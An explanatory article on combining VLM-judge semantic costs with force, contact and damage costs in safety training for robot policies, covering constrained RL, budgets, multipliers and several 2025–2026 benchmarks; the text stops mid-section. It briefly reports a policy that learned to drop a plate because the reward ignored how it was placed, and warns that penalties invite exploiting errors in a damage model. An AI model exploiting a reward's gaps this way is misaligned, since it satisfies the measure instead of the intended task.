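# Combining semantic judge costs with physically measured costs in robot safety training

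## Two kinds of safety cost and how a robot is trained on them

A robot that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid harm if its developers penalize unsafe behaviour during training. The penalty, called a safety cost, can come from a written rule or an AI model that identifies danger from the scene, or from force sensors (in simulation, the physics engine) that measure what the robot touches and how hard. Neither source covers every harm, so developers have reason to use both, and how they combine them affects what the robot learns. Most of the evidence comes from simulation studies from 2025 and 2026.

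### What a task reward leaves out

Many general-purpose robots now run on a vision-language-action model (VLA), a policy (a learned rule for choosing the next action) that turns camera images and an instruction into motor actions. In the standard design described by *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2026), an image encoder extracts features from the camera frames, a large language model combines them with the instruction, and an action decoder produces the commands for the arm. A current example is Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5, introduced in November (Parada, *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, 2026).

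Most VLAs learn by imitation. Developers record people controlling a robot as it performs a task, then train the model to give high probability to the action the person took at each step. Open X-Embodiment, a widely used collection, holds about a million such demonstrations from 22 types of robot. The training objective has no term for harm, so any caution in the robot's behavior comes from the demonstrations.

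Some developers follow imitation with reinforcement learning (RL), in which the robot tries things out and the algorithm makes well-rewarded actions more likely. The reward can depend only on whether the robot completed the task. In *RL Token* (2026), a human supervisor labels the end of each episode (one attempt at the task), and the robot gets 1 for success and 0 for failure. A robot that cracks a wine glass while delivering a mug of water still gets 1. *OopsieVerse* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) points out that most simulators also base the reward and the conditions for ending an episode only on whether the robot finished the task.

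*SafeVLA-Bench* (Fan, Xu et al., 2026) replayed episodes from existing VLA benchmarks and checked them against limits on contact force (200 newtons), how far the robot shifts a bystander object (5 mm), how far it tilts what it carries (15 degrees) and several other quantities. Fifteen policies that succeeded at more than 90% of their tabletop tasks broke at least one limit in 18–28% of episodes. In simulated kitchens, 38–56% of the successful episodes were unsafe by this test. These results show that a success rate can't replace a safety score, but they are weak evidence of how often anything would have broken, because the limits are proxies and nudging a salt shaker 6 mm counts as a violation.

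### Meaning and measurement

Safety training usually gives the robot a cost as well as a task reward. A cost is a non-negative number that penalises the policy for unsafe behaviour at a time step, and the training algorithm keeps it separate from the reward.

A semantic cost depends on what a situation means. *Semantically Safe Robot Manipulation* (Brunke, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm carrying a cup of water above a laptop. A collision checker would pass the motion because the arm touches nothing, but a spill would ruin the laptop. The same path would be fine if the arm were carrying a dry sponge. The paper sorts semantic safety rules into spatial relations (no water above electronics), behaviour (move more cautiously with a knife) and pose (keep the cup upright). *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes semantic safety as a matter of innumerable "long-tail"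 commonsense constraints. Nobody can write them all down, so researchers rely on a model instead.

The judge is the rule set or model that assigns the semantic cost. It is often a vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text as input and outputs text or scores. In *ShieldVLA*, Tayal and Nambi (2026) found free-form VLM verdicts too noisy to train on. For two of their navigation tasks, they instead asked the VLM five narrow questions about every camera frame, such as how close the nearest obstacle was and how much room the robot had to manoeuvre. The VLM answered each on a scale from 0 to 1. They combined the answers in a weighted sum to get a severity between 0 and 19, then calibrated it against a single safe-or-unsafe label for the whole episode.

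A physical cost comes from measured or simulated contact, force, torque, displacement or damage. *Safe Learning for Contact-Rich Robot Tasks* (Zhang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) defines physical safety through force envelopes, which limit how large a force may be, how fast it may rise and how much impulse it may deliver. The limits are tighter near fragile surfaces. Balaji and colleagues calculate the damage that force, heat and liquid do to each object.

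The two costs differ in timing as well as source. A judge can assign a cost to holding water above a laptop before any spills, whereas a simulated damage model assigns one only once liquid reaches the keyboard. The two kinds also overlap. Tayal and Nambi ask the VLM five questions, one of which is whether the robot is touching an obstacle now, which a force sensor could answer better. Fan and colleagues' 15-degree limit is a measured angle, but it matters only because a tilted cup may spill.

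### A mug, a laptop and a shelf

Both kinds of cost can arise in the same task. Suppose a robot arm has to carry a full mug of water along a kitchen counter. An open laptop lies on the direct route, with a wine glass next to it, and a shelf juts out at the height of the robot's elbow. The arm takes the direct route. The mug is above the laptop for 12 time steps, and the judge assigns a semantic cost of 1 to each because water is above electronics. Meanwhile, the elbow presses on the shelf. For 8 time steps the force sensor reads 30 newtons, which is over the limit of 20, so each of those steps has a physical cost of 1. The mug arrives without anything spilling or breaking, and the episode ends with a task reward of 1, a semantic cost of 12 and a physical cost of 8.

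The force sensor detects nothing in the laptop case, since nothing touches the laptop. The judge is poorly suited to assessing the elbow, because the camera may not show it and an elbow against a shelf looks much the same at 3 newtons as at 30. Both signals can respond to the wine glass. The judge may assign a cost when a heavy mug passes close to something fragile, and if the mug then knocks the glass, the sensor registers the impact.

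*Foundation-Model-Guided Topology-Aware Semantic Risk Fields for Manipulation* (Lee, Guo and Kavraki, 2026) tests the laptop half of this scene in simulation, with an arm carrying a cup of water near a laptop. If a board sits between the cup and the laptop, the risk drops because a spill would land on the board. A judge that applies only the rule "no water above electronics" would still penalize the arm for carrying the cup over the board.

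### Budgets and multipliers

Training a robot by subtracting costs from its reward at a fixed rate works poorly because nobody can calculate in advance which penalty will produce which level of safety, as Ray, Achiam and Amodei explain in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If the penalty is too small, the robot learns unsafe behaviour, and if it is too large, the robot may learn nothing. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the alternative with a self-driving car that earns money per trip and pays a fine per collision. The acceptable collision rate is chosen first, and the fine is then adjusted until the car meets it.

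The formal version is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, state it as follows, where π is the policy, J(π) its expected total reward per episode and J_i(π) its expected total of cost i:

maximise J(π) subject to J_i(π) ≤ d_i for each cost i

(The totals usually discount later steps a little, which makes no difference here.) The budget d_i is the highest expected cost per episode that the constraint allows. For the mug, a developer might set a semantic budget of 5 and a physical budget of 4. The direct route exceeds both, with a semantic cost of 12 and a physical cost of 8.

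To solve the problem, the standard method folds the constraints into a single expression, the Lagrangian:

L(π, λ) = J(π) − Σ λ_i (J_i(π) − d_i)

Each λ_i is a multiplier, a penalty weight of zero or more. While the multipliers stay fixed, this is ordinary RL on a modified reward: the task reward minus λ_i times each cost. Kushwaha and colleagues read the multiplier as the "price" of violating a constraint. The algorithm alternates between improving the policy at current prices and correcting the prices:

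λ ← max(0, λ + α(J − d))

J is the average cost over the latest batch of episodes and α is a small step size. The example in the table covers only the semantic cost, with d = 5, α = 0.01 and a multiplier that starts at zero. Its costs are invented to show the arithmetic.

| Update | Average semantic cost J | J − d | λ before | λ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | +7 | 0 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 9 | +4 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
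| 3 | 3 | −2 | 0.11 | 0.09 |

At the start, the robot gets no penalty for being above the laptop, so it flies straight over. After the first update, the penalty for 12 steps above the laptop is 12 × 0.07 = 0.84, which is most of the 1 point the robot earns for delivering the mug. The robot now goes around the laptop in some episodes, and the average falls to 9 steps. That is still over budget, so the multiplier rises to 0.11. By the third batch the average is 3, and the multiplier falls. The max(0, …) matters when the multiplier is close to zero. Without it, a robot that stayed under budget for long enough would end up with a negative multiplier, which would reward it for holding water over the laptop.

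The multiplier in the last row is still falling. If it keeps falling, cutting across the corner of the laptop becomes worthwhile again, the cost goes back over 5, and the multiplier has to rise again. This oscillation is the method's known weakness. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, showed that it happens because the update responds only to the accumulated excess, so the multiplier lags behind the cost. They added terms for the current excess and its rate of change, which damped the oscillation in their tests. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between this version and a plain Lagrangian method on its own tasks, even after heavy tuning, and *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) proposes a new controller to reduce the oscillation.

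The method reduces safety costs but also lowers task performance. Ray and colleagues added a Lagrange multiplier to PPO, a common RL algorithm, and tested it across the 18 constrained environments of Safety Gym. The excess over the cost budget fell to about 3% of plain PPO's, and the task return fell to 24% of plain PPO's. SafeVLA, an early safety-training method for VLAs, uses the same Lagrangian scheme.

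### Average budgets and hard limits

A CMDP budget limits the average cost per episode. If 19 episodes out of 20 never bring the mug near the laptop and the twentieth holds it there for 100 steps, the average is 5 and the policy is within budget. Similarly, a policy could stay within the elbow's budget with many gentle episodes and one in which the elbow tears the shelf off the wall.

*Saute RL* reports how wide the gap can be on a task in which a simulated wheeled car drives to goals past hazards. The method of Stooke and colleagues had an average cost of about 14 per episode during training, but one episode in ten reached 48 or more, and one in a hundred reached 83. A variant that constrains the costliest episodes instead of the average lowered the average to about 1, yet the worst 1% of its episodes still reached 39. The paper's own method, which adds the remaining safety budget to what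 the policy observes, had an average of 0.22 with little loss of task reward.

A hard limit is a bound that the robot must not cross at any step. Kushwaha and colleagues give motor torque as an example, since exceeding the maximum even once can permanently damage the hardware. Training alone rarely guarantees such a bound, so developers usually add a filter that checks every command and changes unsafe ones before the robot executes them. Tayal and Nambi criticise Lagrangian training of VLAs because it controls expected cost and still permits occasional critical violations. Their method trains a second network to estimate whether the robot can still stay safe from its current state, and switches from pursuing reward to recovering safety when the estimate is that it can't. The finished policy runs without a filter, so this method doesn't guarantee a hard limit either.

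Setting the budget to zero gives a hard limit in principle, because costs are never negative and an average of zero therefore means no violations. But the update rule then has J − d ≥ 0 in every batch, so the multiplier can rise but never fall. Each false alarm from the judge would permanently increase the penalty for approaching the laptop. This follows from the formula and is not an experimental result, but it suggests that a zero budget suits a reliable sensor better than a fallible judge.

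Either kind of cost can be treated as a hard requirement or a soft cost. Lee and colleagues treat collisions as a hard requirement and semantic risk as a soft cost that the planner trades against other aims. Brunke and colleagues put the rule about water and laptops into a filter, along with the collision limits, and the filter blocks any command that would break the rule. Their guarantee covers only the dangers that the language model lists, so if the list omits the laptop, the filter will not keep the robot from carrying water over it.

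### What the CMDP leaves undecided

The CMDP allows any number of costs but doesn't specify how they should relate to each other, so a developer who wants to use both signals has four questions to answer.

The developer could keep the mug's semantic budget of 5 and physical budget of 4 separate, or merge them into a single budget of 9. With a merged budget, the robot could use up all 9 above the laptop as long as its elbow stayed clear of the shelf. Ray and colleagues went further and combined every hazard in their experiments into one yes-or-no cost.

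The developer needs a way to avoid counting one event twice. When the mug knocks the wine glass, the judge and the force sensor may both assign a cost to the collision, and the robot would then learn that one broken glass is as bad as two.

The developer has to decide how much cost to assign when the judge is uncertain. For example, the camera's angle may not show whether the mug holds water. If the judge estimates a 60% chance that it does, the developer could assign the full cost, 60% of it, or none.

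Which signal should take priority when they conflict, for example when the judge rates the elbow's contact with the shelf as harmless but the sensor measures 30 newtons?

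## Turning contact, force and damage into a cost

In the mug example, the elbow's physical cost is 8 because the developer set a force limit of 20 newtons and added a cost of 1 for every time step above it, no matter how far above. With a limit of 200 newtons, the same press against the shelf would have a physical cost of 0.

### Contact, force, torque and displacement

At each step, a physics simulator computes which bodies are touching and the force between them. Most of these contacts are harmless, like a laptop resting on a counter. To find the ones that matter, Fan and colleagues label each body in SafeVLA-Bench as robot, target object, bystander or furniture. They drop the static contacts present from the start, then record the largest remaining force at each step.

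The simplest cost is a contact flag, which is 1 when the robot touches something it shouldn't and 0 otherwise. A flag suits contacts that should never happen, such as the arm hitting itself, but works badly in a kitchen, where a robot touches things all the time. Fan and colleagues recorded a flag for the arm touching furniture but left it out of their safety score because it is on too often in cluttered scenes to be informative.

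A force limit distinguishes light contact from a hard impact. A limit on joint torque, the load on the arm's motors, mainly protects the robot. Fan and colleagues cap torque at 87 newton-metres, the limit for the four largest joints of the Franka Panda arm, and none of their 22,500 episodes exceeded the cap. A torque cost with this cap would have been zero in every episode, so it would have had no effect on training these policies.

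Displacement measures how far contact has moved an object, such as a salt shaker. It catches gentle pushes that a force limit misses. In one set of tabletop tasks, the VLA π0.5 pushed a bystander object more than 5 mm in 23.5% of episodes but exceeded the force limit in only 1%.

These signals also last for very different lengths of time. In episodes that broke the force limit, the longest stretch above it was typically one control step (a twentieth of a second) in the tabletop tasks and four steps in the kitchen tasks. A displaced object typically stayed displaced for more than 40 steps, because nobody put it back. If a developer assigned a cost of 1 to every step in violation, a nudged salt shaker would add about 40 times as much cost as a hard blow lasting one step. This ratio is calculated from the reported durations, and no experiment has tested its effect on training. Adding cost for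 displacement only while it grows would avoid the problem.

### Where the 200-newton ceiling comes from

Fan and colleagues set their force ceiling at 200 newtons, based on ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification that limits force by body region for robots working alongside people. Because no people appear in the simulated scenes, Fan and colleagues call the ceiling a proxy, not a certified safety limit.

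The International Organization for Standardization, ISO (2025), published the current edition of ISO 10218-2, its safety standard for industrial robot applications, in February 2025. According to The Robot Report, a trade publication, the revised ISO 10218 now includes the requirements for collaborative robots previously published separately in ISO/TS 15066. One clause covers risk assessment for contact between moving parts and operators. The final draft, ISO (2024), also has clauses on power and force limiting and on verifying biomechanical limits. Power and force limiting is used for robots that usually work without safety fences, where, as the machine-safety firm IBF Solutions notes, contact with a person can occur.

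Biomechanical limits cover only what a human body can bear, so a developer can't use them to decide how hard a robot may press on a shelf or a wine glass. The standard is also written for industrial sites, which are very different from a home kitchen. In its scope text, ISO lists access by the public or non-working adults alongside work with molten metals and acids.

The right limit for an object may be far below 200 newtons. Zhang and colleagues give "do not exceed 5 N on cable" as an example of a rule that a developer could turn into a force constraint. Fan and colleagues define a 50-newton tier for fragile objects but don't use it in their main results.

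The choice of force ceiling strongly affects how many episodes count as unsafe. At 200 newtons, an average of 46% of successful kitchen episodes broke at least one limit. That figure rose to 71% at 100 newtons and fell to 26% at 500. Policy rankings were less sensitive to the limits. Where a moderate change to a limit altered any score, the same policy still ranked first in 39 of 57 comparisons. This is somewhat reassuring for a benchmark but less so for training, because a budget applies to the absolute cost and not to a ranking.

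### Binary and graded costs

SafeVLA-Bench has eight families of constraints. Each has a limit, and all but one also have a "severe anchor", the value at which a violation counts as fully severe.

| Constraint | Limit | Severe anchor |
|---|---|---|
| Arm against furniture | 200 N | 400 N |
| Held object against furniture | 200 N | 400 N |
| Peak force in any contact | 200 N | 400 N |
| Displacement of a bystander object | 5 mm | 10 mm |
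| Tilt of a held object during transport | 15° | 30° |
| Held object slipping in the grip | 2 cm | 5 cm |
| Joint torque | 87 N·m | 174 N·m |
| Arm touching itself | any contact | none; always scores 1 |

A binary cost treats a contact of 201 newtons and one of 500 newtons as the same violation. To tell them apart, Fan and colleagues calculate a depth between 0 and 1, where x is the worst value in the episode:

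depth = min(1, max(0, x − limit) / (anchor − limit))

A force of 201 newtons gives a violation depth of 1/200 = 0.005. A force of 500 newtons gives 300/200 = 1.5, which is capped at 1. An episode's score is the depth of its worst violation, and the Violation Severity Index is the average score over all episodes.

Dividing by the gap between limit and anchor removes the units, which puts newtons, millimetres and degrees on one scale. A contact of 300 newtons and a mug tilted by 22.5 degrees both have a depth of 0.5. Fan and colleagues point out that equal depth doesn't mean equal harm. The anchors for force are based on a factor of two that ISO/TS 15066 uses to relate brief and sustained contact with people, and most of the other anchors are double the limit. A developer who adds these depths together is assuming how much spilled water matters relative to dented furniture, which nobody has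 measured.

The Violation Severity Index is an evaluation score, but its formula could also serve as a graded training cost. Reducing impacts from 500 newtons to 300 would lower this cost by half a point per impact, but would leave a binary cost unchanged because both forces exceed the limit. The graded cost is weak just above the limit, where 200 contacts at 201 newtons add up to the same cost as one at 400. It also stops rising at the anchor, so a 4,000-newton impact adds no more than a 400-newton one. A binary cost is therefore better at keeping the robot below the limit, and a graded cost is better at keeping it from going far over. A developer could combine them by adding a fixed penalty for crossing the limit to the graded cost. These points follow from the formula, but Fan and colleagues did not train a policy with it as a constraint.

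### Limits that a task has to break

Some tasks require the robot to exceed a limit. Sliding a bottle into a wine rack means tilting it by about 60 degrees, so a 15-degree limit would penalize every successful attempt. To handle this, Fan and colleagues tag each task with what it involves and which signals the simulator provides, and tag objects with properties such as "spillable". A constraint applies only if all the tags it requires are present and no tag rules it out. The tags for the wine rack switch off the tilt limit, and so does the tag for an empty bowl, which has nothing to spill. Each task has between three and seven constraints that apply.

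The tags make the physical cost depend on semantic judgments. A sensor can measure an angle of 20 degrees, but somebody has to decide whether the object holds liquid and whether the task calls for tilting it. In SafeVLA-Bench, people made that decision in advance for each type of task. This takes less compute and is more predictable than asking a VLM about every frame, but the tags can't adapt to what happens during the episode. For example, one task is to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. Closing the door deliberately moves part of the scene, so the tags switch off the displacement limit for the whole episode. If the robot shoves a neighbouring object while it is still carrying the mug, the displacement limit won't register it.

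Tags don't settle every case. In one kitchen task, moving an object from a drawer to the counter, every successful episode of every policy broke at least one limit. Fan and colleagues leave open whether a safe success is possible or whether the limit is wrong for the task. This matters for constrained training because, if no safe success exists and the budget is tight, the average cost stays over budget as long as the robot keeps succeeding. The multiplier then rises until the robot stops completing the task.

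### Training on the safety labels

The fifteen most successful tabletop policies are unsafe in 18–28% of episodes, so they can still improve in ways that a success label doesn't measure. Counting force violations only when they last at least two control steps lowers the range to 10–22%, so brief spikes account for some of the unsafe episodes but not most of them.

To see whether the labels could improve the π0.5 policy, Fan and colleagues ran it 1,600 times on ten tabletop tasks. It succeeded 1,577 times, but 202 of those successes broke a limit, nearly always by pushing a bystander object more than 5 mm. They then made 607 pairs of safe and unsafe successes that started from the same position. They trained the policy on these pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred attempt in each pair more likely relative to the other.

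The share of safe episodes rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, averaged over three training runs, and the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. The safe share varied widely between runs, from 88.5% to 94.5%. Imitating the safe successes raised the safe share less, to 86–88%. A method that scored each attempt by safe success minus severity, then labelled it good or bad, lowered the safe share slightly, to 84.0%, though Fan and colleagues tried this method only once.

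The comparison within pairs probably helps because both attempts succeed from the same position, so the main difference left to learn is the safety violation. But the method has no budget or multiplier, so a developer can't choose how much cost is acceptable. The test also used the same ten tasks as the training, with new starting positions. And since almost all the violations were displacements, the result provides little evidence about whether a robot can learn to reduce force this way.

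### From force to damage

A single force limit for all objects doesn't account for what the robot is touching. Balaji and colleagues address this in OopsieVerse with DamageSim, a simulator add-on that estimates how much damage each object takes. Every object starts with a health of 100 and loses health when damaged. If an object has several rigid parts, its health is that of its most damaged part, so a cabinet with a broken door counts as broken.

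For mechanical damage, DamageSim first splits the contact forces on a part into two components. The component along the part's acceleration is impulsive: when the mug knocks the wine glass, the glass speeds up in the direction of the push. The remaining component is sustained, as when a gripper squeezes a glass that doesn't move. The model then calculates a load and the damage it causes at that step:

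load = α × impulsive force + β × sustained force

damage = Λ × max(0, load − threshold)

The threshold works like a material's yield point, below which the object takes no damage. Λ sets how quickly damage builds up above the threshold, and α and β set how sensitive the object is to each kind of force. A wine glass has α = 1, β = 0.5, a threshold of 15 and Λ = 100. A knock of 14 newtons does nothing, while one of 16 newtons causes 100 points of damage and destroys the glass. A steady squeeze does no damage below 30 newtons. A coffee cup has a threshold of 150 and Λ = 1, so a knock of 160 newtons causes only 10 points of damage.

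The formula is graded, but for fragile objects the cost is almost all-or-nothing. This is realistic for glass, but it gives the robot little warning, because a slightly gentler knock doesn't reduce the cost until it falls below the threshold.

Thermal and fluid damage use the same pattern of a threshold and a rate. At each step, a laptop loses 0.1 health points for every degree above 50 and 5 points for every particle of simulated liquid beyond the first 20 touching it. If 40 particles from the mug land on it, it loses all its health in one step. Of the two simulators that Balaji and colleagues use, only OmniGibson tracks temperature and liquid, so the same spill in RoboCasa would cause no damage.

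The table uses three methods to set a physical cost for single time steps from the mug example. The forces are invented, and the elbow's contact with the shelf counts as sustained. The last column uses the published settings for the robot and the wine glass.

| Event | Contact flag | Depth (200 N limit, 400 N anchor) | Health lost in DamageSim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow presses on the shelf at 30 N | 1 | 0 | Robot: 0 |
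| Elbow presses on the shelf at 201 N | 1 | 0.005 | Robot: 26 |
| Elbow presses on the shelf at 500 N | 1 | 1 | Robot: 86 |
| Mug knocks the wine glass at 25 N | 1 | 0 | Glass: 100 |

The broken glass is the worst event under the damage model but has zero cost under the 200-newton limit. A robot trained on the depth score would have no reason to avoid the glass unless a displacement cost penalized the movement. The contact flag registers the knock, but it assigns the same cost to the elbow leaning harmlessly on the shelf.

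### Training against damage

Balaji and colleagues train robots by subtracting damage from the task reward:

reward = task reward − w × (mechanical + thermal + fluid damage)

This is a fixed penalty with a weight w that the developer chooses, not a constraint with a budget. The paper shows how the same damage could serve as the cost in a CMDP, with a budget in points of health, but its experiments don't train a robot that way. Even with a simple penalty, the damage needed rescaling in the shelving task, where a success earned 1 point but a single knock to a wine glass could cause hundreds of points of damage. After rescaling, the penalty never exceeded 1.

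The penalty was tested on three simulated tasks. An episode counted as safe if the robot completed the task and every object kept more than 95 points of health.

| Task | Starting point | Safe completion without the penalty | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a cereal box on a shelf of fragile items | Policy that imitates demonstrations | 13% | 33% |
| Move a cup of water near a laptop | Policy that imitates demonstrations | 20% | 100% |
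| Place a plate on a counter | No prior training | Almost 0% | Over 80% |

In the plate task, the robot without the penalty learned to drop the plate, because that was the quickest way to bring it closer to the target. The task reward covered only distance and success, so it didn't discourage dropping. With the penalty, the robot put the plate down gently.

The gains are large, but DamageSim was used both to train the robots and to evaluate them. The gains show that a robot can learn to do well on DamageSim's measure of damage. Whether it would break fewer real glasses depends on how well DamageSim matches real glass.

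The real-robot trials are relevant to that question, though they used a different training method. Balaji and colleagues trained two imitation policies in simulation and ran them on a Franka Panda arm. They trained one on demonstrations collected without damage feedback. For the other, they removed every episode in which an object's health had fallen below 95. Each policy made 10 attempts at shelving a cereal box and 10 at pouring water near a laptop. The unfiltered policy behaved unsafely in 75% of attempts, for example by toppling a fragile object or spilling water on the laptop, compared with 15% for the filtered policy. Both finished the task about equally often, at 70% and 75%.

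With 20 attempts per policy, the exact rates are uncertain, but a gap of 60 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance. The gap suggests that the simulated damage labels identify behaviour that is also harmful in reality. It doesn't show that a damage penalty in reinforcement learning would transfer as well, because a penalty, unlike filtering, gives the robot an incentive to exploit any error in the damage model.

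### Predicting contact before it happens

Force and damage become measurable only once contact has begun. *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a predictor to estimate, from the current scene and the robot's next eight actions, how likely the robot is to touch an obstacle at each step. The training labels are contact flags from a simulator. For each set of four tasks, the predictor learned from 1,500 recorded episodes, half of them with a collision. On episodes held back from training, it ranked a step with contact above one without 91–97% of the time.

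The robot then practises inside a world model, a video model that generates what the cameras would see after each set of actions. The robot tries 16 versions of an episode from the same start, and the predictor estimates the probability of contact at each step. The training algorithm needs one cost per episode, so *SafeDojo* averages only the 16 highest probabilities in each episode, because averaging all of them would hide short collisions. It calls this method top-M averaging (M = 16).

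Suppose an episode lasts 240 steps, and the predictor gives a 90% chance of contact at 8 of them and 2% at the rest. The average over all 240 steps is about 0.05. The average over the 16 highest-risk steps is (8 × 0.9 + 8 × 0.02) / 16 = 0.46, well over *SafeDojo*'s budget of 0.2. The standard update then adjusts the multiplier using the average cost of the 16 versions.

With top-M averaging, the budget applies to the mean predicted risk over an episode's 16 riskiest steps, not to the expected number of steps in contact. An episode with 16 steps of certain contact has a cost of 1, and so does one with 100. Three steps of certain contact cost 3/16, or about 0.19, which is within budget if the predictor gives no risk elsewhere. The formula therefore allows a brief collision to pass, even a hard one. The paper notes that meeting the budget on predicted costs doesn't establish that the robot meets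 the original constraint in deployment.

On simulated tabletop tasks with obstacles near the target, *SafeDojo* completed 53.3% of episodes without touching an obstacle, compared with 45.0% for SafeVLA, which learned from collisions in the simulator itself. When the obstacles were in new places along the robot's path, the results were nearly equal, at 49.6% and 49.5%. In 50 trials on real Franka arms, *SafeDojo* completed 70% without contact, compared with 36% for SafeVLA. All the collision data came from simulation, so the method needed no recordings of unsafe behaviour on a real robot.

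The paper also tests the method on a single task with parts removed one at a time. Without the contact predictor, safe completions fell from 48% to 38%. The starting value of the multiplier had a larger effect. Safe completions were 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Training lasted only 20–100 updates, so the multiplier had little time to adjust from a bad starting value.

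A forecast of contact counts as a physical cost because its labels come from measured contacts. Unlike a contact sensor, however, it may predict a collision that would never happen or miss one in an unfamiliar scene. A developer who uses it has to check its false-alarm rate and recall, just as for a VLM judge.

### What the measurements miss

All three systems depend mostly on contact, so they miss the mug held above the laptop. SafeVLA-Bench has a tilt limit, but a level mug stays within it, even above electronics. Fan and colleagues say that human proximity, heat damage and actual spills would need additional signals. *SafeDojo*'s labels record whether the robot touched an obstacle, but not how hard it hit or how narrowly it avoided one.

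Even when the simulator models an effect, its measurement may be inaccurate. MuJoCo, the physics engine behind SafeVLA-Bench, calculates contact once per simulation step. This smooths out short, sharp impacts, and Fan and colleagues warn that the size of the peaks depends partly on the engine. Since 64% of the tabletop force violations never lasted longer than one control step, many of the most important readings are also the least reliable.

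DamageSim adds material parameters that people chose by hand. In the published settings, a wine bottle takes damage above a load of 50, but a beer bottle does so above 15, the same as a wine glass. Balaji and colleagues invite users to make objects more or less fragile depending on the behaviour they want to model, and don't present the values as measured properties. They also suggest that language models could help set the values, which would make the physical cost depend partly on a model's judgement.

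Fan and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tried to add a constraint on twisting forces. It took a few dozen lines of code and caught violations that the other constraints missed. But the only threshold they had was the torque limit of the arm's joints, which doesn't apply to a twisting force on an arbitrary part of the robot. They left the constraint out of the safety score because they could not justify its threshold.

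Measurement becomes a problem on a real robot. Of the nine signals that Fan and colleagues' constraints need, a standard robot arm provides three directly: joint torque, self-collision and whether the gripper is holding something. Five more, including all the contact forces, need calibrated sensors and new thresholds. The ninth, bystander displacement, needs cameras or other tracking equipment because the robot's own sensors can't detect that a nearby object, such as a salt shaker, has moved.

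A sensor's position determines which contacts it can detect. A force sensor in the wrist would detect the mug hitting the wine glass, since the mug is beyond the wrist, but not the elbow pressing on the shelf. To detect the elbow contact, the robot has to estimate the outside force from its joint torques and work out where on the arm it acts. Neither method would detect the glass tipping over onto the laptop, because the robot isn't touching the glass or the laptop by then. The wrist sensor also measures the weight of the mug and the force needed to accelerate it. A full mug weighs about 6 newtons, and if the software doesn't subtract that weight, the error is large compared with a limit of 20 newtons.

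Cheaper robots may have no usable force signal. Fan and colleagues tried their method on an SO-101, a low-cost arm without torque or wrist force sensors, and had to drop six of the eight families of constraint. An author labelled each attempt for the other two, grasp slip and bystander displacement, by watching the videos. Four of the 26 successful attempts were unsafe because the object slipped or fell from the gripper too early, though it still landed in the box.

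## How often a model judge and the contact record disagree

A VLM judge may assign a cost when the contact sensors register nothing, or assign no cost when the sensors record harm. In either case, the judge may be wrong, or both signals may be right because they measure different things.

| | Both signals are right | The judge is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Judge assigns a cost, sensors register nothing | A full mug passes above the laptop and nothing spills | The judge mistakes an empty mug for a full one |
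| Sensors record harm, judge assigns no cost | The elbow presses on the shelf, but the developer asked the judge only about water near electronics | The developer asked about contact, and the judge misses the elbow |

A more accurate judge would remove the disagreements in the right-hand column but not those in the middle one. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) gives examples of harms that no fixed distance measure captures well, such as placing a heavy item on a fragile surface or leaving a container unstable. A good judge should assign a cost in those cases even when the contact record shows nothing wrong.

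A benchmark can measure how often the judge is wrong only if the judge evaluates something the simulator also records, and contact is the obvious choice.

### Recognising contact from camera images

Wang, Xu and Huang (2026) built a benchmark called TouchSafeBench in *Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration*. They simulated 2,940 episodes in which a four-legged Spot robot shares an indoor space with a person. In half of them the robot follows the person, and in the other half both move objects. At every step, the simulator recorded whether the robot was touching the person or the surroundings. They used these contact flags as the correct answers.

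The test has two tasks, each with 450 short clips split evenly between three answers. In the first task, the VLM classifies the robot's current state as safe, touching the surroundings or touching the person. In the second, it predicts whether either kind of collision is about to happen, usually within a second. Some of the safe clips are near misses, in which the robot comes within 1.5 metres of the person.

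The VLM receives images from three moments in each clip. In the basic version, they come from two first-person cameras, one on the robot's arm and one on the person's head. Another version adds two third-person cameras.

In May 2026, Wang and colleagues tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, which Google trained for spatial and physical reasoning. One human expert labelled the same clips. The main score is Macro-F1. For each possible answer, F1 combines recall with precision (how often that answer was correct when given), and Macro-F1 averages F1 over the three possible answers. The table gives the scores for colour images, in per cent.

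| | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | Human expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current state, first-person cameras (Macro-F1) | 51 | 47 | 50 | 58 |
| Current state, all four cameras (Macro-F1) | 56 | 51 | 46 | 74 |
| Early warning, first-person cameras (Macro-F1) | 41 | 48 | 42 | 60 |
| Early warning, all four cameras (Macro-F1) | 48 | 49 | 41 | 75 |
| False alarms on near misses, first-person cameras | 77 | 64 | 34 | 47 |
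| False alarms on near misses, all four cameras | 74 | 70 | 34 | 22 |

The false-alarm rates come from the early-warning task, and Wang and colleagues treat differences of less than about 20 points as noise.

The direction of the errors depended on the question. When asked about the current state, the models mostly missed contact. Averaged over all models and types of input, they recognised 39% of collisions with the person and 21% of collisions with the surroundings. Guessing at random among the three answers would have caught 33% of each. The models leaned towards answering "safe", and correctly recognised 76% of ordinary safe clips and 79% of near misses.

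When asked for a warning, the same models raised too many alarms. They recognised only 39% of ordinary safe clips and 44% of near misses as safe. They correctly identified 57% of imminent collisions with the person and 34% of those with the surroundings. In about half of their errors on imminent collisions with the surroundings, they identified the person as at risk. A training cost that treats both kinds of collision alike would still be positive in those cases, but a developer reading the judge's explanations would look for the problem in the wrong place.

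### What these error rates would do to a training cost

These rates would cause both kinds of error in the mug example. The calculations below use the published averages and assume they apply to a robot arm, which no experiment has tested.

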